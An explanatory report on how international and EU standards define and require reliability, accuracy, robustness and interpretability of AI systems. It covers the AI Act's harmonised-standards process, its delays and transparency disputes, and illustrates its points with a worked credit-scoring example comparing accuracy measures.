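# Reliability and interpretability as safety requirements in AI standards

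## Reliability, interpretability and the kinds of standard that mention them

AI standards are documents in which expert committees set out how organisations should build, test, describe and manage AI systems. The committees increasingly count reliability and interpretability among what a safe system needs, alongside assessments of the risks to people's rights, security and public safety. The subject matters most in the European Union, where the AI Act of 2024 sets high-level requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards.

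Suppose a lender uses an AI system to score loan applicants. A software company trained the system on records of past loans and sells it under its own name, which makes it the "provider" under the Act. The lender is the "deployer" because it uses the system. An applicant fills in a form, the system returns a score, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan.

People involved with a credit-scoring system can mean different things by "reliable". The provider's engineers would probably check whether applicants with high scores repay more often than applicants with low ones. The loan officer may only want the same application to get the same score on different days. The lender's risk managers will ask what happens to the scores in a recession, and its IT department will ask whether the service stays up. "Interpretable" also means different things to different people. An engineer wants to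 follow the calculation from form to score, the loan officer wants to know how far to trust a score that looks odd, and the applicant wants to know why the lender said no.

### Reliability, accuracy and robustness

A reliable system consistently does what its makers intend. Many international AI standards take their vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" (ISO/IEC, 2022), and ISO is preparing two amendments to the standard. The same wording appears in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page on which members of the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, set the committee's definitions side by side.

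Whether the scoring system meets this definition depends on what somebody intended. The definition also specifies no time period or operating conditions, both of which railway engineers expect. ERA's *Reliability*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, describes a reliable item as one that performs as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". An engineer can calculate the item's reliability from a record of past failures. The Bureau of Indian Standards seems to have noticed the gap. Its draft AI standard repeats the ISO/IEC definition and then adds a "reliability level", a measure of failure-free operation over a specified period.

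Accuracy is how often, by a chosen measure, a system's outputs are right. TS 5723, a general vocabulary of trustworthiness (ISO/IEC, 2022), defines it as the closeness of results to the true values, or to values that people accept as true. TR 29119-11, a report on testing AI (ISO/IEC, 2020), defines it as the proportion of a classifier's predictions that are correct. The first definition suits a system that estimates a probability of default, and the second suits one that sorts applicants into good and bad risks. Under the second definition, a model that predicts repayment for everybody looks accurate wherever most borrowers repay.

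Both definitions also assume that someone knows the right answer. For example, a lender finds out whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Testers use the term "test oracle problem" for the general difficulty of establishing the correct result of a test.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No lender's system could meet that definition literally, because some recession or garbled form will always make it perform worse. A draft standard on neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-3, contains a narrower idea called stability, which means that the output stays the same "under specified perturbations on input". A tester can check this by changing the spacing in an address, or rounding an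 income to the nearest whole unit, and seeing whether the score changes. Stability is a modest property, since a system that gave every applicant the same score would also have it.

The committees also disagree about which of these properties include others. Reliability and robustness are separate entries in the 2022 vocabulary. ISO/IEC 25059, a software quality model for AI, treats robustness as part of reliability, as ISO/IEC (2023) point out in ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on proving robustness mathematically. EU law covers most of these properties under accuracy and robustness. Even the meaning of "performance" varies. According to arc42, a reference site for software architects, software engineers usually mean speed, while AI researchers mean something closer to correctness.

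ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024), a guide to evaluating AI quality, has a chapter on reliability that covers maturity, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness. Correctness is in a different chapter. A scoring service that never goes down and recovers quickly from faults could therefore do well on most of the reliability chapter even if it misjudges applicants every day.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

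Transparency means making information about a system available to those who need it, whether or not anyone understands its inner workings. Explainability is the ability to state the main factors behind an output in terms a person can follow. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system works or what its output means. A lender that publishes a fact sheet about its scoring system makes the system more transparent. If the lender can tell an applicant that a short credit history and large existing debts lowered the score, the system is to that extent explainable. If the model is a short list of points that an officer can add up by hand, it is also interpretable.

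Official usage is less orderly. The table compares the 2020 testing report and the 2022 vocabulary with TS 6254, a specification on explainability and interpretability published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

| Term | ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), as quoted by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How accessible the algorithm and data are | Relevant stakeholders have appropriate information available to them | Relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information |
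| Explainability | How well someone understands how the system reached a given result | The system expresses the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand | A given human audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour |
| Interpretability | How well someone understands how the underlying technology works | No entry | Covered by "explainability"; separate entry only for "intrinsic interpretability" |

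Some of these differences would change what a lender has to do. The 2025 text keeps the 2022 definition of transparency but replaces "made available" with "communicated". A lender that puts a document on its website has made information available, but it may not have communicated anything to a particular applicant. The 2022 definition of explainability refers to humans in general, whereas the 2025 definition refers to "a given human audience", so somebody has to decide which audience. The drafters list developers and loan applicants among their examples of people with different needs. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly says in *What goes into an explanation?* that the right explanation depends on the setting and on who will receive it, including staff who must pass the reasons on.

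According to a note to the 2022 definition, an explanation should answer the question "Why?" but need not include an argument that the decision was the best one, so an applicant could receive an accurate explanation of a bad decision.

TS 6254 concedes that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency". Some people use "interpretability" to mean exactly what it calls explainability, and it declines to distinguish the two. The working page of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 gives only one definition of interpretability, taken from the 2020 testing report and marked as an early definition that is now deprecated. ISO/IEC still offers that report for free but charges 204 Swiss francs for the 2025 specification, so readers who will not pay get the older definition.

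Transparency has received the closest study. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents published between 2019 and 2024, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989, the European Commission's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI and an OECD framework for classifying AI systems. They assessed each document against 24 criteria, phrased as questions beginning "Does the document distinctly…", and answered yes, no or unclear. At least two researchers read each document, and a larger group settled their disagreements.

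No two of the seven documents had fully compatible ideas of transparency, and three defined it unclearly or not at all. All but one included explaining individual outputs. The exception was an IEEE standard on ethical system design that covers much more than AI. All seven listed end users as an audience for transparency, but only four listed testing and auditing organisations, and only two dealt specifically with regulators, who would have to check the systems. The list in ISO/IEC 22989 omitted people who are affected by a system but do not use it, such as loan applicants. That last finding may be a little harsh, since the standard defines a "stakeholder" as anyone a decision can affect. However, the list refers to "relevant" stakeholders, so it is arguable whether these people are included.

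The study is a pilot that predates TS 6254, and it reports that the ratings took some interpretation. Its explanation for the disagreement is still persuasive: the drafters mostly began with measures they wanted, such as disclosure of training data, and left readers to infer the concept from those measures.

### What a standard is and what force it has

A standard is a common reference document that a recognised body has approved by a set procedure. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, which take part in technical committees and vote on drafts. Their AI committee, JTC 1/SC 42, had 44 published documents and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a Luxembourg data sheet dated July 2026. JTC 21, the equivalent committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, had 18 published and 35 in development. Professional bodies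 such as the engineers' association IEEE also write standards.

Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it, though European standards written to support an EU law can give companies that follow them a legal advantage. National standards bodies have less freedom. When CEN and CENELEC adopted the AI vocabulary as EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023 in June 2023, their members had until December to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The adoption did not require lenders to use the word "reliability" as the standard defines it.

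How much a document can require depends on its type, and the technical report is the weakest type. ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020), an overview of trustworthiness in AI, surveys threats to AI systems and methods for making them more reliable or easier to explain. Its scope excludes the specification of levels of trustworthiness. Because it is a survey, nobody can comply with it or breach it.

Guidance documents, such as TS 25058, contain recommendations. TS 25058 is the quality guide with the chapter on reliability, and the ISO catalogue now lists it for revision. It recommends that developers test on data representative of real operating conditions and settle the final tuning, such as the cut-off between classes, with the business users. It gives no exact measurements or thresholds because these "vary depending on the nature of each system". For the loan system, the business users who help choose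 the cut-off are the people who want to lend. They may well choose sensibly, but an outsider could not use the guide to show that they had chosen wrongly.

A management-system standard places requirements on the organisation. Under ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the main AI example, an organisation has to set policies for its AI work, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review how well these arrangements are working. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 covers the auditors. The certificate applies to how the organisation runs its AI work, so a lender with a poor scoring model could still hold one if it had a working process for finding and dealing with poor models.

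The last kind of standard sets requirements that somebody can test against a particular system or its records. The final draft of TS 42119-2, on testing AI systems, comes fairly close. National bodies voted on it between 9 June and 4 August 2025, and it then moved towards publication. ISO/IEC (2025) describe the draft as "requirements and guidance" and tie it to two existing standards on running and documenting software tests. An assessor could ask the provider of the loan system for its test plan and results and check whether they exist in the proper form. How well the system must do in the tests is a separate question. Under the draft's risk-based approach, the risks that people identify in a system guide the choice of tests, so a provider that overlooked a risk might never run the test that would reveal it.

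TS 25058 and TS 42119-2 are both labelled "technical specification", although the first contains advice and the second includes requirements. The verbs are a better guide than the label, because ISO and IEC documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

### Sectors and settings

Horizontal standards apply to all sectors, and vertical standards to a single sector or use. TS 5723, the trustworthiness vocabulary, is intended for use "horizontally" wherever organisations use information technology. The advantage is consistency, since a hospital and a bank can buy from the same supplier and mean the same thing by "accuracy". The disadvantage is that a horizontal standard cannot specify how accurate a system should be, because an error that is tolerable in one sector can be disastrous in another. Railway engineers can measure reliability in running hours or kilometres,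 but those units make no sense for a credit score, so people who know lending would have to choose the unit and the limit. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* lists one place where they could do this, a joint working group between the international AI committee and ISO/TC 68, the committee for financial services.

In a "socio-technical" approach, assessors consider an AI system together with the people, organisations and institutions that use it or are affected by it. Genovesi and colleagues apply the term to VDE SPEC 90012, a German scheme for describing how far a product containing AI upholds values such as privacy and transparency. The US standards agency NIST takes a similar view in its AI risk framework. Suppose two branches of the lender use the same scoring system. In one, officers have time to question an odd score and the authority to overrule it. In the other, officers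 have a target for applications per hour and follow the score. The model's accuracy on a test set is the same in both branches, so an assessor who looked only at the software would miss that applicants face different risks of wrongful refusal.

A requirement in these documents can be judged by what it obliges someone to do and who could tell if they had not done it. A rule that explanations must be "appropriate" largely leaves the provider to decide what to do, and an applicant who is refused a loan cannot check whether the provider complied. If a rule instead requires the provider to test the model on loans from a year it was not trained on and keep the results, an auditor can ask for them. The applicant still cannot see the results, and poor results break no rule unless a minimum level of performance has also been set.

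## How a duty in EU law becomes a technical standard

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but the Act does not define that level. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the company that sells the loan-scoring system has this duty but cannot learn from the law whether its model is accurate enough. Legislators left the level undefined on purpose, following a policy called the New Approach. Since 1985, the EU has used this policy to write only "essential requirements" into many of its product laws and has relied on European standards for the technical detail.

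Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, covering risk management (Article 9), data (10), technical documentation (11), record-keeping (12), transparency towards deployers (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products so that they comply with the Act.

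### From request to vote

The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the European Commission tells the standards bodies which legal requirements to cover and by when. The Commission sent its first AI request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and replaced it in June 2025 with a version that follows the Act's final text. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency and information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Interpretability and explainability are not on the list, so any requirements on them have to come under another subject, most obviously transparency.

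JTC 21, the joint AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards in five working groups. Experts join through their national standards bodies. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. By early 2026, seven European Commission officials had registered as "European Counsellors". According to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman at that time, they attend meetings and explain the law but have no vote and do not draft. The Commission regards standardisation as a private activity and says it has no power over the technical content of a standard that follows the law and the standardisation request.

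The Commission can, however, refuse to give a standard legal effect, as the drafters know. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. That November the Commission told JTC 21 that it would assess every requested standard before the public saw it, according to the December 2025 edition of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. By then officials had read the cybersecurity draft and asked for so many improvements that its drafters began "a comprehensive redrafting exercise".

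The Commission's assessors use a checklist that they agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should apply to the product, not to a company's competence or resources. A standard that simply repeated "appropriate level" would fail the clarity criterion. The last criterion is hard to apply to quality management, because Article 17 regulates the company. The draft quality management standard had clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence", so the assessors presumably use some judgement.

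CEN and CENELEC then open a public enquiry by sending the draft to their national members, which collect comments from anyone in their country, including people who belong to no standards body. Some countries close their consultations before the European deadline. The drafters then deal with the comments, and the national members hold a formal vote on the final text.

Only EN 18286, the quality management standard, has completed the whole process. The working group agreed its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The scope in the draft covered organisations that provide AI systems in general, and the scope in the later entry adds that the standard is mainly for those that supply high-risk ones. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under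 the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July.

### Citation and the presumption of conformity

Publication by CEN and CENELEC has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. Counting to 14 October, the standard took exactly a year to go from agreed draft to citation.

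A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from the presumption of conformity, which moves the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities. An authority that doubts the system complies has to show that it does not. The presumption extends only to the duties that the standard covers. The drafters list these in Annex ZA, which matches clauses of the standard to articles of the law.

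EN 18286 therefore helps the loan-scoring company with Article 17 but not with Article 15, and nobody has yet settled how accurate its model should be under Article 15. The October 2025 text of EN 18286 itself relies on unfinished work. For more on fundamental rights, it refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard, which was then still a working draft.

A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a cited standard if it thinks the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

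### What a provider does without a cited standard

A provider has the same legal duties whether or not a harmonised standard exists, but without one it has to do more to work out how to meet them and prove that it has. The loan-scoring company would have to choose its own measure of accuracy, decide what level is appropriate, test the system and defend those choices in its technical documentation. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, they need an outside body to do the assessment.

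The company could borrow from international standards, though these would give it no presumption of conformity. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard against which auditors already certify companies, for Article 17, but concluded that its purpose and its concept of risk differ too much from the Act's. JTC 21 has nevertheless proposed adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, so "EN" on a standard's cover does not necessarily mean that it has legal effect. The committee is also preparing a technical report on the planned set of standards, partly to help companies prepare before the standards are available.

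Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt its own technical requirements, called "common specifications", in place of a harmonised standard. They carry the same presumption of conformity, and a provider of a high-risk system that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Act's preamble (European Union, 2024) allows for common specifications where a harmonised standard is late, departs from the Commission's request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. If the standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before considering a common specification.

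Although the Commission has complained about delays, it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidelines. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* describes this work, which officials began because they expected several standards only by April 2027. The loan-scoring company can learn from guidelines how the Commission reads Article 15, but they do not shift the burden of proof. The Commission's reluctance to write specifications is understandable, because its officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise in JTC 21 and would need the same expertise themselves.

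By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for providers of general-purpose AI models. It refers them instead to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### Missed deadlines and unfinished standards

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. After they missed that deadline, the revised request gave them until August 2025, which they also missed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, lists every requested standard except EN 18286 as still in development in October 2026. The table gives the most recent dated record for the main standards on the ten requested subjects, and JTC 21's plan as of the end of 2025. "prEN" marks a draft.

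| Standard | Subject and AI Act article | Latest dated stage | Source | Plan at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (17) | Cited, 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert | Enquiry to close 22 January 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (9) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité | Draft finished by mid-December 2025 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (12) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité | Enquiry on 23 January 2026, in one draft with transparency and oversight |
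| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (13) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité | As for logging |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (14) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité | As for logging |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy (15) | Project begun, 4 August 2026 | DIN | Enquiry on 11 February 2026, in one draft with robustness |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness (15) | Project begun, 4 August 2026 | DIN | As for accuracy |
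| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (15) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité | New draft by Christmas 2025 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias (10) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité | Working draft by early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets (10) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité | Working draft by early 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment (43) | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité | Enquiry by February 2026 |

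Accuracy and robustness, the two properties that make up most of reliability in EU law, have the latest start dates. At the end of 2025, the trustworthiness standard, prEN 18229, had two parts, and the second covered both properties. JTC 21 later split up the two parts. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for part 4, on accuracy, and DIN gives the same date for part 5, on robustness. The drafters probably have text to work from, since they had expected to send the combined draft to public enquiry in February 2026. But the two new projects were only starting when that enquiry should already have been over.

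The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had tried to prevent this sort of delay. On 30 September 2025 they postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Between 14 and 16 October they agreed on further measures, and *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains them. A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. The standards bodies could also publish a draft without a formal vote if the result of its public enquiry was positive. They were aiming to publish in the last quarter of 2026.

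The November 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that some JTC 21 experts raised concerns about the decisions and that the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. CEN and CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. When CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, however, the drafters address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a weakness in the robustness standard during the enquiry, providers could rely on the weak version until JTC 21 replaced it, unless the Commission refused to cite it. For EN 18286, by contrast, the drafters revised the text after the enquiry and the members then voted on it.

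The EU also changed the law to delay the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying them only once standards and other support were available. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates instead. It dates from 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 rather than 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

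Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the duties begin even if the standards aren't ready. EN 18286 took a year to go from agreed draft to citation. At that pace, a text on accuracy agreed in December 2026 would be cited just as the loan-scoring company's duties began, leaving it no time to build and test its system against the cited version. Skipping the vote might save a few months, and a well-connected company can prepare from the drafts that circulate before citation.

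### Who writes the standards

Private organisations make the main decisions about detail in this process. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group concluded that the drafting should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and secure a better balance of interests.

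The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, her office raised the concern that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as well as technical choices. For example, a committee that decides how the loan-scoring company should measure bias is partly deciding which kinds of unequal treatment the company has to look for.

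Corporate Europe Observatory argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that Big Tech firms have too many seats in JTC 21. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the committee's experts. Its figure comes from a questionnaire sent out in March 2025 by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and the Commission holds no official statistics on the experts' employers. A headcount also does not show who writes most of the text or who pays for the experts' time, so the evidence does not settle how much influence industry has.

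The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes engineers who know the systems, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It added that AI providers could not take part at all if JTC 21 adopted the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members declare that they have no conflict of interest. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but a weaker one against publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

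EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standardisation, and all four follow the AI work. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. EU grants pay for part of this work. They cover standards work in every field and average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 a year for the trade union confederation. The Commission accepts that the length and cost of the process still limit what such groups can do.

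It is easier to show that the drafting is confidential than to show who influenced it. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies that take part, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what, or whom they work for, without consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for affiliations, agendas and minutes, officials answered that they did not hold them. CEN and CENELEC replied to the inquiry that they had done more than is customary to inform the public, citing a website, a LinkedIn group, the public enquiry and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. Through these channels, the public can find out what stage a draft has reached but not which company proposed a clause.

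Access to finished standards is a separate problem, because CEN and CENELEC's national members sell them. The Commission accepts that the 2024 judgment obliges it to disclose standards that form part of EU law, but says that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. By that reasoning, EN 18286 has been subject to disclosure since October 2026, but the drafts on accuracy and robustness are not. The Commission also says that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter to the Commission's president on 30 April, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The timing of disclosure matters to anyone who wants to influence a standard, because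 the public gains the right to read it only after the drafters have finished.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office published the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

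The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on her suggestions. Changing the general EU law on standardisation, Regulation 1025/2012, may be a stronger route, since it sets out the Commission's powers to request and cite standards. The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace it, and Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the technology policy group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Parliament and the member states could use the new regulation to impose binding rules on openness, but these would probably come too late for most of the AI drafts.

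## What a reliability requirement has to specify

Until JTC 21 finishes its standards on accuracy and robustness, the loan-scoring company has little to work from except the text of Article 15, which AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces in its guide to robustness. Paragraph 1 contains the "appropriate level" wording and requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so legislators evidently thought the existing ones inadequate. Under paragraph 3, the provider's instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

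Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the provider may use backups or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a lender that retrained its model only on loans it had approved would never find out that the model was wrong about the people it refused.

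"As resilient as possible" sounds stricter than "appropriate". Read literally, it would require a company to keep adding backup servers without limit. Regulators presumably won't read it that way, but neither phrase comes with a measure, a threshold or a test. Even "accuracy" is a loose term here. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) points out that the Commission, in its standardisation request, uses the word to mean a system's capability to perform its task and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy.

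To check a system against a requirement, an outsider needs to know five things:

- the task, such as predicting whether an applicant will repay within three years
- the performance measure, such as the share of predictions that are correct
- the range of conditions, such as applications from every region, or from a recession year
- the allowed drop in performance under those conditions
- the procedure, including who chooses the test data and when

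A testable requirement for the loan system might be: "The share of correct predictions about repayment may be at most three percentage points lower on applications from the year after the training data ends than on the original test set, and an independent tester must choose the applications." People could object to any part of this requirement, but each part is specific enough to debate. Article 15 leaves all five points to the provider. Annex IV of the Act does require the provider to document and justify its accuracy measures and to report the expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups, so an authority can see some of the choices afterwards.

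### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans and 80,000 of them would repay. Model A refuses 4,000 applicants who would repay and approves 4,000 who would not. Model B refuses 7,000 who would repay and approves 1,000 who would not. Each model makes 8,000 mistakes, so each is 92% accurate.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Good applicants approved | 95% | 91.25% |
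| Bad applicants refused | 80% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the two rows above) | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Approved loans that default | 5% | 1.4% |
| F1 score for finding good applicants | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| F1 score for finding bad applicants | 0.800 | 0.826 |

The F1 score combines two measures: what share of the people a model puts in a group belong there, and what share of the people who belong there it finds. Model A scores higher if the company counts finding good applicants as success, and model B scores higher if it counts finding bad ones. Customers would therefore learn very little from "an F1 score of 0.95" unless the company said which group it meant.

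The choice between the models depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one wrongful approval counts as much as U wrongful refusals, model A's mistakes add up to 4,000 + 4,000U and model B's to 7,000 + 1,000U, so model B is better when U is greater than 1. A lender would probably put U above 1, since it can lose most of the loan in a default but loses only the profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. But model B refuses 3,000 more people who would have repaid, and those people might put U well below 1.

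Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices of this kind behind any accuracy figure: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Very few moles are malignant, so a program that called every mole harmless would look even more accurate than a lending model that predicted repayment for everybody. A developer can give missed cancers extra weight through a factor like U, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this relies on the controversial assumption that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

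Reporting several measures separately makes the trade-offs easier to see than combining them in one score. The developer still has to make those trade-offs when setting a threshold for each measure. For example, the company selling model A could report that the model catches 80% of bad applicants, but it would still have to decide whether 80% is enough.

The test data can also make a model look more reliable than it is. If the developer of a program that detects melanoma has several photographs of each patient, and puts some in the training data and others in the test data, the test is a poor guide to how the program will do on new patients. The same is true of repeat applications from one borrower. A developer may also want the test data to match the population in sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis, but a small dataset cannot match every combination of these, so some combinations go almost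 untested.

The last choice, the acceptable score, depends on what the system is for. Software that replaces dermatologists should do better than they do, whereas software that supports family doctors may be useful with a lower score. Even the comparison with humans is ambiguous, because the developer could use the average dermatologist or the best one as the standard. The paper reports no experiment, but the loan figures support its main claim, because nobody can choose between models A and B on technical grounds alone.

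### How far performance may fall

Now suppose the lender expands into a new region and the applications start to look different. Model A's accuracy falls from 92% to 88%. The model passes if the tolerance is five percentage points but fails if it is three. The law doesn't specify which measure or tolerance to use.

How a company expresses the tolerance also matters, because a drop in accuracy can look smaller than the rise in mistakes it represents. When accuracy falls four points, from 92% to 88%, mistakes rise by half, from 8,000 to 12,000 per 100,000 applicants. Accuracy also doesn't show whom the extra mistakes affect. If the mix of applicants has stayed the same and all 4,000 extra mistakes are wrongful refusals, the number of good applicants refused has doubled from 4,000 to 8,000.

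A model's accuracy can change even if its error rate within each group of applicants stays the same. If a recession meant that 40,000 of the 100,000 applicants would default, and these error rates held, Model A's accuracy would fall to 89%, because it is weak at spotting bad applicants and there would be more of them. Model B's would rise to 92.75%. The two models were equally accurate in good times, so their original accuracy could not show that they differ in robustness to this recession.

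### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) organises these decisions into two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it has to withstand ("robustness to what"). The developer of a children's video filter would want it to keep letting through very few harmful videos, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop that uses AI to spot shoplifters may accept false alarms as long as the system catches most thieves. Which changes matter depends on the use, the data and the type of model.

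They compare two published studies of medical imaging to show how far the answers can diverge. Both studies used convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model, to detect disease. One looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested the model against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. These attacks alter an image slightly to fool the model. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It trained the model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on more images from Shenzhen and on a US dataset. Both studies compared the model's AUROC before and after the change in images. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The kidney study also reported how often the attacks succeeded.

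Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in context lead to very different evaluations. The two studies tested different things, but it isn't clear that they had to. Someone could tamper with an X-ray, and the kidney model also has to handle slides from unfamiliar hospitals. Its developers trained it on a US-based cancer archive and tested it on slides from Aachen. A standard could reasonably require both kinds of test for both systems. The X-ray comparison also changed what the model had to find. The Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones showed features associated with it, and this difference might partly explain a fall in AUROC.

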